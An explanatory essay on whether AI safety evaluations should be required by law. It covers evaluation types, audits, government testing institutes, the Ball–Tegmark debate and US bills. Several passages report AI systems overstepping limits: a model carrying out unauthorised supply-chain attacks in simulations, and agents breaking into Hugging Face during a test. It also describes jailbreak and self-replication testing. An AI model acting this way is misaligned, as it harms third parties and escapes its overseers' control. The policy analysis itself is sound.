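# Should AI safety evaluations be required by law, or will labs adopt them once experts agree?

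## What a safety evaluation is and what it means to require one

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can or would cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards hold. The companies that train the most capable general models are called labs, or "frontier developers" in statutes. They run some of these tests themselves, pay outsiders to run others, and let some government agencies test models before release. No federal law in the United States requires them to do any of this.

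People disagree about whether the law should require AI safety evaluations. Some argue that labs would voluntarily adopt a credible test if it won broad support among specialists, so a legal requirement should come later or not at all. Opponents reply that some labs would refuse, or would drop the test once it put them at a disadvantage. Others would require evaluations by law now and let experts work out what they must include as they learn more. All of them use the words "evaluation", "audit" and "mandatory", but they often mean different things by them.

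### Capabilities, safeguards and conduct

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and stay there. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later steps of copying themselves and keeping their access. Those scores are now more than a year old, but AISI's caveat about them still applies. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in practice or that it would try.

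Testers assess capabilities in several ways. When the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, it described starting with automated tests, which are broad but shallow, and using them to decide what human experts should examine in depth. It also described "uplift" studies, which compare what a bad actor could do with the model to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

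A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get past a model's protections. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, and time how long it takes to find one. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The test shows how much effort a skilled team needs, but someone still has to decide how many hours are enough.

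Safeguards can also hide capabilities, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows. For this reason, labs often give US government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026. A model's capability score and safeguard score may therefore come from different versions, and neither score alone shows how risky the released product is.

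Safety evaluations can also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust.) A capability test would have shown only that Astra could carry out such attacks. It is harder to establish how well behavior in a simulation predicts behavior in real work.

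### How an audit differs

An audit is an outside check of whether a lab's controls work and whether the lab follows its own rules or the law. It can be done without testing the model. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about bad results. If the framework promises a certain test before every release, running that test is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether the lab ran the test, whether it ran it on the version it then released, and whether managers pressured the safety team to sign off early.

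Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest version of the idea in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to see training processes, governance records and model internals, interview staff, and assess the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses models it never releases. A company could therefore fail the audit even if its model passed every test, because the model was too easy to steal.

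Brundage and his colleagues also grade audits on a four-level scale, by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best of current practice, and at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the lab. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so no auditor could meet a law that required the highest level today. This admission is more credible because they want audits to spread, and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, supports requiring them.

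The vocabulary is inconsistent. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, uses "third-party assessment" for all assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying by outsiders. A politician who calls for "independent evaluators" could therefore mean people who test models or people who inspect companies, so it helps to check which.

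### Who does the testing

The lab knows its model better than anyone else, but it is the least credible evaluator and has a deadline to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams are pressured to narrow a test's scope or approve a release too soon.

A paid contractor brings outside skill, but usually works under a private contract, and the lab can strongly influence when the test happens, what it covers and what can be published. Independent third-party evaluators may be free of conflicts of interest but still lack the access they need. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the big labs can limit that access or forgo the evaluations altogether. In practice, the line between contractor and independent evaluator is blurry and depends mostly on who pays and who controls publication.

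Governments became involved in safety evaluations in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons: labs' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national-security tests require. The institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests leading models before and after launch. It is not a regulator. techUK (2024), a trade association, stressed that the institute does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe" and that developers decide whether to release them.

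CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also works by agreement. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of its record uses the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major US lab now took part, counting Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

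The American arrangement is also fragile. In May the center had no permanent legal standing. In November AP reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework for early government access to models, and the White House finalised one in August. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what the labs were volunteering for.

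### A ladder of compulsion

"Voluntary or mandatory" is too coarse a choice for this dispute. There are at least six degrees of compulsion, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Private practice: a lab tests as it sees fit, or admits outsiders under the bespoke contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe, whose terms the public rarely sees.
2. Public promise: the heads of six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
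3. Benefit for those who take part, such as government contracts or legal protection: the nearest American instance is CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, which NIST says will support evaluation at the procurement stage.
4. Duty to publish: California's SB 53 makes large labs publish a safety framework, while leaving them much of the choice of tests.
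5. Duty to test or be audited: the EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general models to evaluate them.
6. Pre-deployment approval: under the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, release would generally depend on a lab's carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

In the strict sense, a mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, to carry out or undergo an evaluation or audit. Only a duty to test or be audited, and the stronger requirement of approval before deployment, meet this definition. A lab that only had to publish could comply by testing very little and truthfully saying so.

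A lab that is required only to test a model could also get an alarming result and release the model anyway, unless another rule stopped it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, has made this point about outside testers, who she says "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes her and asks whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes. Requiring approval before deployment closes this gap, but it gives a public authority the power to hold up a product.

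### How the camps first lined up

The two sides stated their positions publicly in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI companies to account. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records those positions. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, and the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, wanted mandatory audits. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters including pre-deployment testing, and the US Chamber of Commerce and R Street, a free-market think tank, sided with OpenAI.

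Two labs with much the same product gave opposite answers, so the disagreement was not simply between industry and its critics. Among the critics, three advocacy groups (Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC) warned that regimes relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the industry's leaders and burden small firms.

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) includes two prominent objections to a mandate, cost and the lack of standards. The Chamber said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That could hurt a small business, and the consultation covered all kinds of AI, including hiring software. But the cost objection is weak for a company that spends billions on computing.

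The complaint about standards has held up better. TechNet, a trade group, called it premature to mandate independent audits, and a comment on hiring software argued that mature, accepted standards for judging bias did not yet exist. That kind of objection would no longer apply once good standards existed. The Developers Alliance objected to mandates regardless of standards, writing that accountability measures should be voluntary and that companies should assess their own risk. The claim that labs will adopt evaluations once experts agree falls somewhere between these positions. It also depends on a good standard being developed, but adds a prediction that labs will then adopt it without being required to.

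NTIA thought that companies might well run evaluations voluntarily, but that legal requirements might also be necessary. It judged the costs of mandatory audits manageable.

In September 2026, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill is not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that its Democratic sponsor was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

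### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the case for letting the law wait has five links:

1. A credible test exists.
2. Experts back it, meaning this named test and a shared reading of its results. Agreement that testing is a good thing does not count.
3. Every lab that matters adopts it.
4. Labs keep to it when the result is costly, for example when it means holding back a model while a rival releases one.
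5. Law steps in if they do not.

Adoption by every lab matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, partial participation puts the careful labs at a disadvantage and leaves the public exposed to the least careful ones.

The links about existence and expert backing depend on whether experts can agree on a test. CDT's explainer says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Adoption depends on whether customers, insurers and courts reward testing. Competition could also stop labs from adopting a test, but it matters most for whether they keep to one when the result is costly. What labs have already done without a legal duty is direct evidence of whether they will adopt tests and keep to them. Other industries provide cases where the whole chain can be examined and the outcome is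 known. The laws now in force are evidence on the last link, because they show whether a legislature can write a duty to test and whether that duty changes what labs do.

If no credible test exists, labs have nothing to adopt and a legislature has no specific test to require. This is much of the appeal of a law that creates a duty and lets experts define its content later.

Unlike the other links, the one about law is a backstop that matters only if a lab refuses or abandons the test. People who trust legislatures to act quickly at that point can worry less about being wrong about the labs, while those who expect legislatures to act only after a disaster need to be far more confident that labs will adopt the test before agreeing to wait.

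## The case for voluntary adoption first and law later

Dean Ball argued for waiting to legislate in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had since moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants companies to convince independent experts that a powerful system is safe before they release it. Ball told him to turn his worries into a test with an acceptable threshold and get enough credible people to support it. If he did, Ball said, "I kind of think that labs would probably just run it", with no need for a law. The quotation is from *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of the debate.

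The remark was a heavily hedged aside, and it covers only whether a lab would run a test, not whether it would act on a costly result. His separate hunch about that was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google would not release a model that looked likely to overthrow the US government, and would probably call the government instead.

According to host Shapira's own transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known about the harm. He had a point, because a lab can hold back a dangerous model only if it knows the model is dangerous. Ball's hunch about releases is therefore worth little without a good test.

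### Experience before rules

The aside rests on a theory about the order in which safety rules should develop. According to Ball, Americans usually build a technology and spread it through the economy before they regulate it. When it hurts people, courts deal with the harm first, through liability suits. Companies and specialists gradually settle on standards that reflect what went wrong, and governments write those standards into law once many parties accept them. Ball expected this to take a decade or more for AI. He warned that people who write standards without that experience tend to produce "unrealistic and burdensome" ones.

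Ball's best example is aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for many small statements that someone can check, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a particular technical standard, rather than for proof that a plane will never crash. Ball asked what the equivalent statements would be for a model that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a regulator can set an outcome, such as a maximum risk of meltdown for a nuclear reactor, and leave the engineering to the company. But someone still has to calculate the risk, and it is doubtful that anyone can yet do so for a general AI model.

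Ball returned to the theme in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. "You cannot purely think your way to safety," he wrote. His example was Fable, a model that Anthropic had released with very tight restrictions on what it would do. He thought some were excessive but accepted that starting cautiously was probably sensible. Large numbers of users would then have shown Anthropic which restrictions it could loosen without making the model less safe. His argument seems right about restrictions that annoy people thousands of times a day, but less obviously right about a failure that happens once.

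Ball does not oppose all AI law. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models that could enable extreme cyber or biological attacks, because he was not convinced that the next generation of models would pose that danger. He said at the time that a model capable of deliberate, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill, and Ball changed his mind. He later supported SB 53, the bill's narrower successor.

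That is a respectable record, since he said what evidence would change his mind and then changed it. It also gives a rough idea of how long "law later" takes, since about a year passed between o1 and SB 53, which is mainly a duty to publish. In his remark about labs running a test, Ball didn't say what should happen if one refuses. His support for SB 53 and his comment in the debate that AI need not stay unregulated "for all time" suggest that he would accept some law at that point, but they don't indicate which one.

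### What an early law could get wrong

The strongest part of the case is the argument that early law locks in bad tests. Ball gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges drugs largely by average results across big groups of patients. That made sense when doctors thought a disease behaved the same way in everybody. But Ball says that cancers vary from patient to patient and need personal treatments, which such trials are poorly suited to testing. Changing the system is hard because many people now depend on it, including those who run the trials. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, meaning that early choices are hard to undo.

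AI changes faster than medicine, so a test written into law is more likely to become outdated. A test enacted in early 2024, when people mostly used models to answer questions, would probably have missed agents that break into computers on their own initiative. By June 2026, Ball thought a safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. But this is mainly a reason not to write a particular test into a statute, and a much weaker reason to avoid a general duty whose content experts can update.

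Ball also expects any general AI regulator to take on roles it was never meant to have. He asked his audience to imagine a law that required the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each frontier model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but the outcome would not worry him, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. But if a panel that included union representatives were asked whether the model might cost people their jobs, it might block a model that did a great deal of good. Ball thinks the many established businesses and professions that AI threatens would all try to use the regulator against it.

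Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the government. But his own campaign tends to support Ball's prediction. The signatories of his organisation's call to prohibit superintelligence had different concerns. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared losing control of AI, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared for workers, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. A coalition like that would be unlikely to limit a new regulator to one requirement. A statute could still cover only a few named catastrophic harms, and Ball's objection would then depend on a guess about later amendments.

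The third worry is capture, where regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Ball's version of this worry is that power will become concentrated. If the government banned an advanced kind of AI but let an approved group keep researching it, that group would have a monopoly. He fears a society in which a few people control the technology, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little say, and he thinks licensing would make this more likely.

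Capture is a real risk under voluntary arrangements as well as under law. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic and other major companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the smaller labs were unhappy about this. A legislature has to vote in public. Large firms can shape a private negotiation at least as easily as legislation, and their rivals may never find out what they agreed to.

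### Why a lab would volunteer

Ball needs some reason to think that labs would take a test they could refuse, and he gave one in May 2026 in a paper with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that labs give CAISI, the federal testing centre, two or three weeks with a new model before its general release. If CAISI found that the model could threaten critical systems, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director would decide whether a significant incident was imminent. If so, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help public bodies and private organisations find and fix their weaknesses.

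The plan needs no new statute, which matters because Ball and Frazier doubted that existing law lets the president force labs to take part. The most plausible legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry to supply what national defence requires. But they thought none of its powers covered making a company hand over a model for inspection.

They gave labs two reasons to accept a voluntary framework. The first is reputation. If a lab released a powerful hacking model a few days before an election without letting the government look at it, politicians might blame the model for corrupting the result, and the lab would find the accusation hard to rebut. The second is that the alternatives are worse. In their view, labs that cooperated willingly would have the best chance of avoiding compulsory testing.

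That second reason complicates the case for waiting, because labs that volunteer partly out of fear of a mandate have less reason to do so once the fear goes away. A lab that was sure no law would ever come would have only its reputation and conscience to motivate it. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, Ball has also proposed a temporary pause on some state AI rules for developers. Unless a federal rule replaced them, the pause would remove some of the pressure that his own argument relies on.

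### What happened to the June 2026 order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 had much the same design. If a lab agreed, officials could examine its most powerful models for up to 30 days before the general launch, and could have a say in which trusted partners got early access. It expressly ruled out licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) reported.

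Within weeks the arrangement looked much less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic said it had to switch both off for every customer to comply, according to Page (2026) in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. Later that month OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners, whom federal officials approved one by one. OpenAI then said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

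Ball concluded that the order had in effect created a licensing regime. He argued that nobody, including the officials, knew what a lab had to do to get a licence, and that the officials would refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed. He had an interest in the matter because he had just announced that he was joining OpenAI, though he stressed that the essay did not give the company's view.

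A standard was unlikely to come soon. By Ball's account, senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the rest of its staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order. The tests under the executive order were also going to be classified. Ball was alarmed that intelligence agencies might test models against standards that nobody could disclose, according to the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Most experts cannot endorse a test they are not allowed to see, so secrecy is a particular problem for anyone who wants to wait for experts to agree.

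In 2024, Buteau notes, Ball objected that SB 1047's unclear safety duties could give an agency unpredictable discretion. Yet in 2026 federal officials exercised that kind of discretion without any safety statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had already concluded from an earlier White House intervention over Mythos that officials were improvising because no law gave them specific authority to block a model or set a threshold for doing so.

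Ball himself moved partway towards this view. He compared the labs to crypto companies, most of which decided they would prefer clear and predictable regulation after how the Biden administration treated them. He also described how some officials and their allies dismissed catastrophic risk for a year, until the government reversed course and clamped down. Anyone who wants law to come later has to account for that history, because a government that waits may end up legislating in a panic or acting without legislation.

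The August framework still relied on voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

### The September accord and the value of a promise

The White House accord, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, fills a single page. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

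- The company monitors its models during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that get into systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

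The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it provides for no penalties or supervising agency. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but the accord does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test.

This is encouraging for Ball's side, but it does not confirm his prediction that labs would adopt a test once credible experts supported it. The companies accepted the principle of outside checks before anyone had agreed on the test, and they did so at the White House after a summer of pressure from Washington. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had since tied agreements with four outside evaluators to the accord. No one yet knows how a signatory will respond when an auditor's finding would be expensive to act on.

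A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force once a company makes it in public. American law bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that ban without any statute on AI. Broadly, it would have to show that a lab made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their choices. If a lab told its customers that an independent auditor checks its controls but never hired one, the FTC could take action over the false statement, even though no law required the audit.

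This route has gaps. It doesn't cover labs that never made a promise, because they haven't deceived anyone. A lab that changes its mind can openly withdraw its promise before it stops complying. Legal departments also have a reason to keep promises vague, because vague promises are hard to break.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord partly because the FTC might enforce it. It also likes that labs can choose their own auditors, who need no government license, and it expects audits to find faulty procedures before they cause harm. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Most of that is persuasive, though letting labs choose and pay their own auditors also lets them choose lenient ones.

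Cato praises the accord but also asks what would happen if a new frontier lab declined to sign it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the customary standard for the whole industry, but that would take time and litigation. Cato also points out that smaller companies had no say in rules that may later govern them. Nobody has said who decides whether a lab's controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit protects it from prosecution. It is also unclear whether the government would stop at fines or use export controls again. Cato thinks this leaves the executive far too much latitude. So even a group with strong reasons to prefer self-regulation wants limits on what the government can do, which a statute normally supplies.

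### Failures that nobody can learn from

The main objection to learning from experience is that some failures leave no chance to learn. Tegmark accepted that trial and error had worked for cars and fire, but argued that it stops working once a technology is dangerous enough, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and simply be sued for the damage afterwards.

Ball conceded much of this. He said that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion in damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims far short of full compensation. He called such unlikely but enormous harms, or tail risks, a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability.

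But Ball thought governments could regulate the later steps needed to cause harm, rather than the model itself. Someone with a design for a virus still has to make it, so the state can require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, and can control the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Ball worked on some of these policies in the White House. This is a good answer for biology but a weaker one for hacking, the other catastrophe he had in mind, because people can attack software without a laboratory or a supplier.

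He mostly answered the possibility that AI itself takes control and kills large numbers of people by saying it was unlikely, with a probability of around 0.01%. Tegmark said it was over 90% likely that humans would lose control if the country continued with nothing like an FDA for AI, and cited a paper he wrote with MIT students, in which one popular method of controlling a superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Neither probability deserves much confidence, but the gap between them explains most of the disagreement, because at 90% almost any delay to AI would be worth it.

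Even Ball's 0.01% chance of doom amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths, because the host had defined doom as something on the scale of half of humanity dying. That would justify a fairly burdensome law if the law worked, but Ball's better argument is that it might not. He thinks requiring prior approval could make people less safe as well as poorer, and the outcome he fears most is tyranny, with advanced AI controlled by a small group that nobody can remove.

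Ball's timing is harder to defend. On 80,000 Hours he said general superintelligence was probably five to ten years away, perhaps a little longer. That is about as long as he expects safety standards to take. Ball replied "Maybe. Yes." when Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence.

His hunch that labs would not release a truly dangerous model also leaves out harm that occurs before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Keeping a model off the market does not prevent an accident in the lab's own testing. In the June interview about his new job, Ball had already said he expected the most important decisions to concern how labs use their models internally, before public release. Rules that apply only at release, whether voluntary or required by law, would not cover those decisions.

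## The case for requiring evaluations by law without waiting

People who want the law to require evaluations now make three arguments, none of which depends on showing that an AI catastrophe is likely. The first is that labs profit from their models, so they should have to show that the models are safe enough. The second is that a duty to test and report is useful even while the tests are poor. The third is that experts may not agree on a test until after the harm has happened. People often combine these arguments, but they support quite different laws.

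### The burden of proof

Ball would delay the law until specialists agreed on a standard. In October 2025 Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies could build it safely. While experts disagree, labs could continue under Ball's approach but would have to stop under Tegmark's.

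In the debate, Tegmark defended a process closer to drug approval. According to Shapira, Tegmark wanted a company with a powerful system to show a regulator that it could keep the system under control and that the system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Independent experts with no money at stake would then weigh the harms against the benefits and decide whether to approve the system.

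Requiring evaluations by law is attractive because nobody has to list every danger in advance. Tegmark pointed out that banning medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been a poor response to thalidomide, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make drug companies run trials and count whatever side effects appear. He thought the same approach to AI would spare legislators from defining superintelligence, which Ball considered the basic problem with a ban.

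That is only partly right, because a law still has to say which products it covers. Ball gave the example of Lumina, which released a gene-edited bacterium for people to brush onto their teeth. He said the company did not have to consult the FDA because the statute treats such bacteria as probiotics. A lab could look for a similar gap in any definition of a covered model.

Putting the burden of proof on the lab also gives it a reason to look for dangers. Under a voluntary system, a lab that never tests for a danger can release its model in good conscience. If it has to make the case for safety, leaving a danger untested weakens its application. Tegmark expected this to change how labs spend money. His rough guess was that the leading AI companies put about 1% of their budgets into safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials and safety. He said that drug companies respect their safety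 researchers because they help get a product to market first. The comparison is a bit unfair to the labs, since drug trials also establish whether a drug works, but the incentive he described is plausible.

### Testing before anyone agrees on a pass mark

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), an essay from an advocacy group, responds to the common objection that the tests are not yet good enough to mandate. It distinguishes substantive requirements, which set a result that a model must achieve, from procedural requirements, which make the lab carry out an analysis and report it. If today's tests were junk, it would be unreasonable to fail a model on them, but the government could still require labs to run tests and report the results.

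METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, were already running evaluations that the group considered much better than nothing. Given the stakes, the group wanted to make it illegal to deploy a billion-dollar model without any safety evaluation.

Its best point is that people who say they need more evidence before writing safety rules should want the government to start collecting it. The labs hold most of that evidence. The group suggested asking them how much they spend on cybersecurity, how many chips they use for training and how they protect whistleblowers. It also suggested making them report serious safety incidents to outside reviewers. California's SB 53 has since turned parts of that list into law.

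A legal duty to evaluate models and report the results would probably lead to better tests, though not automatically. If several labs reported how they had tested for the same danger, researchers could see where the methods differed. Incident reports would show which tests had missed a problem that later occurred. But nobody would learn anything from a lab that could choose an easy test and report only that it passed, so the duty would have to cover methods and failures as well as scores.

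The argument for a duty to report is the hardest of the three to rebut, partly because the duty would require so little of labs. A lab can comply with it however bad the tests are. Tegmark's rule would require a lab to prove that a model is safe, which it cannot do with a test nobody trusts, so the model would stay off the market until the science improved. Anyone who thinks present tests are poor therefore has a reason to support the duty to report and to be wary of Tegmark's rule.

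### Waiting for agreement

If the law has to wait for expert consensus, someone has to decide who counts as an expert and how many of them must agree. Ball thinks an AI takeover is extremely unlikely, while Tegmark expects one unless the law changes. If legislation has to wait until people with such different views agree, anyone who disputes the risk can delay the law by continuing to disagree. Some of those people will work for the companies the law would cover.

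Conversely, if a lab may not release a model until experts broadly agree that it is safe, the most worried experts can delay its release indefinitely. A statute can avoid both kinds of delay by naming an official who must decide and setting a deadline.

A related argument for waiting is that no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has statistics on them. The Center for AI Policy replied that people can sometimes see a first disaster coming. Geologists were fairly sure that Mount St. Helens would erupt before it did in 1980, although it had been quiet for more than a hundred years and they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. The FBI had intelligence about terrorists training for attacks with aircraft months before 11 September 2001. Both examples are less similar to AI than they seem. The geologists knew that the mountain had erupted before, and people remember the warning about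 aircraft because the attack happened, whereas many other warnings come to nothing.

Ball argued the opposite from recent history. He said that someone who saw today's generative AI five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections, a destroyed media and no software engineers. He thinks people who imagine risks tend to overstate them because they forget that everyone else will adapt. That is a fair warning about slow changes such as job losses, but it is much less reassuring about an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid, where there might be no time to adapt.

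By September 2026, advocates of early legislation could point to real incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to act on these "warning shots" before a true catastrophe. The members noted that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of such events. That same week, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and the House left a day early for a recess lasting through the midterm elections.

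That is a problem for anyone who wants to legislate only if labs refuse a test. Congress had been considering the idea for some time. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, announced an earlier bill to create an AI review office in the Commerce Department to address much the same cyber and weapons threats. That bill never became law. If passing a law takes years even after a warning, it makes sense to begin before the warning is conclusive. But the need to start early doesn't settle whether Congress should require a report or an approval.

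### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is the clearest current bill that would require approval before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had explained his objection to voluntary testing in June, in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He said that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but that the country could not trust that this would always be the norm.

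MeriTalk described how the review would work:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for the models covered, in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.
2. Before a first release, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It does so again before deploying a substantially modified version.
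3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The NSA has 30 days. It can extend the review once, by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
5. The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

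The deadline rule makes the bill much milder than Tegmark's proposal. The lab has to hand over the model, but it can release the model unless the NSA finds a problem in time. If the burden of proof were on the lab, an unfinished review would block release. Until 1962, American drug law also let a drug go on sale by default if the regulator didn't act before a deadline.

The Act's 60-day deadline for decisions would fix part of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when labs could not tell how long officials would hold up their models. But labs would still not know what result would satisfy the NSA unless the regulations defined what counts as too dangerous.

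The Act also does not address two concerns of its natural supporters. Its list of dangers covers misuse of a model, while Tegmark's main fear is that humans lose control of one. And a review before release comes too late to prevent an accident inside the lab. Legislators have struggled to address such accidents even when responding to one. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

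By 17 November the Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump, whose June order ruled out licensing, will still be president. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

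Some legislators want much the same tests to be voluntary. The House Science Committee (2026) published an amendment in June that would let companies make voluntary agreements for evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two texts would have the government look for most of the same things, but they differ on whether a lab can refuse.

### Proving a negative

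Ball's first objection to Tegmark's proposal was that regulators do not generally ask companies to prove a negative, and no honest lab could put the probability of a catastrophe at zero.

Tegmark answered with his reactor example, in which the law limits the risk, by his account to one meltdown in 10,000 years. This deals with the logical problem, since nobody is asking for zero risk, but leaves the practical problem of how to support the number.

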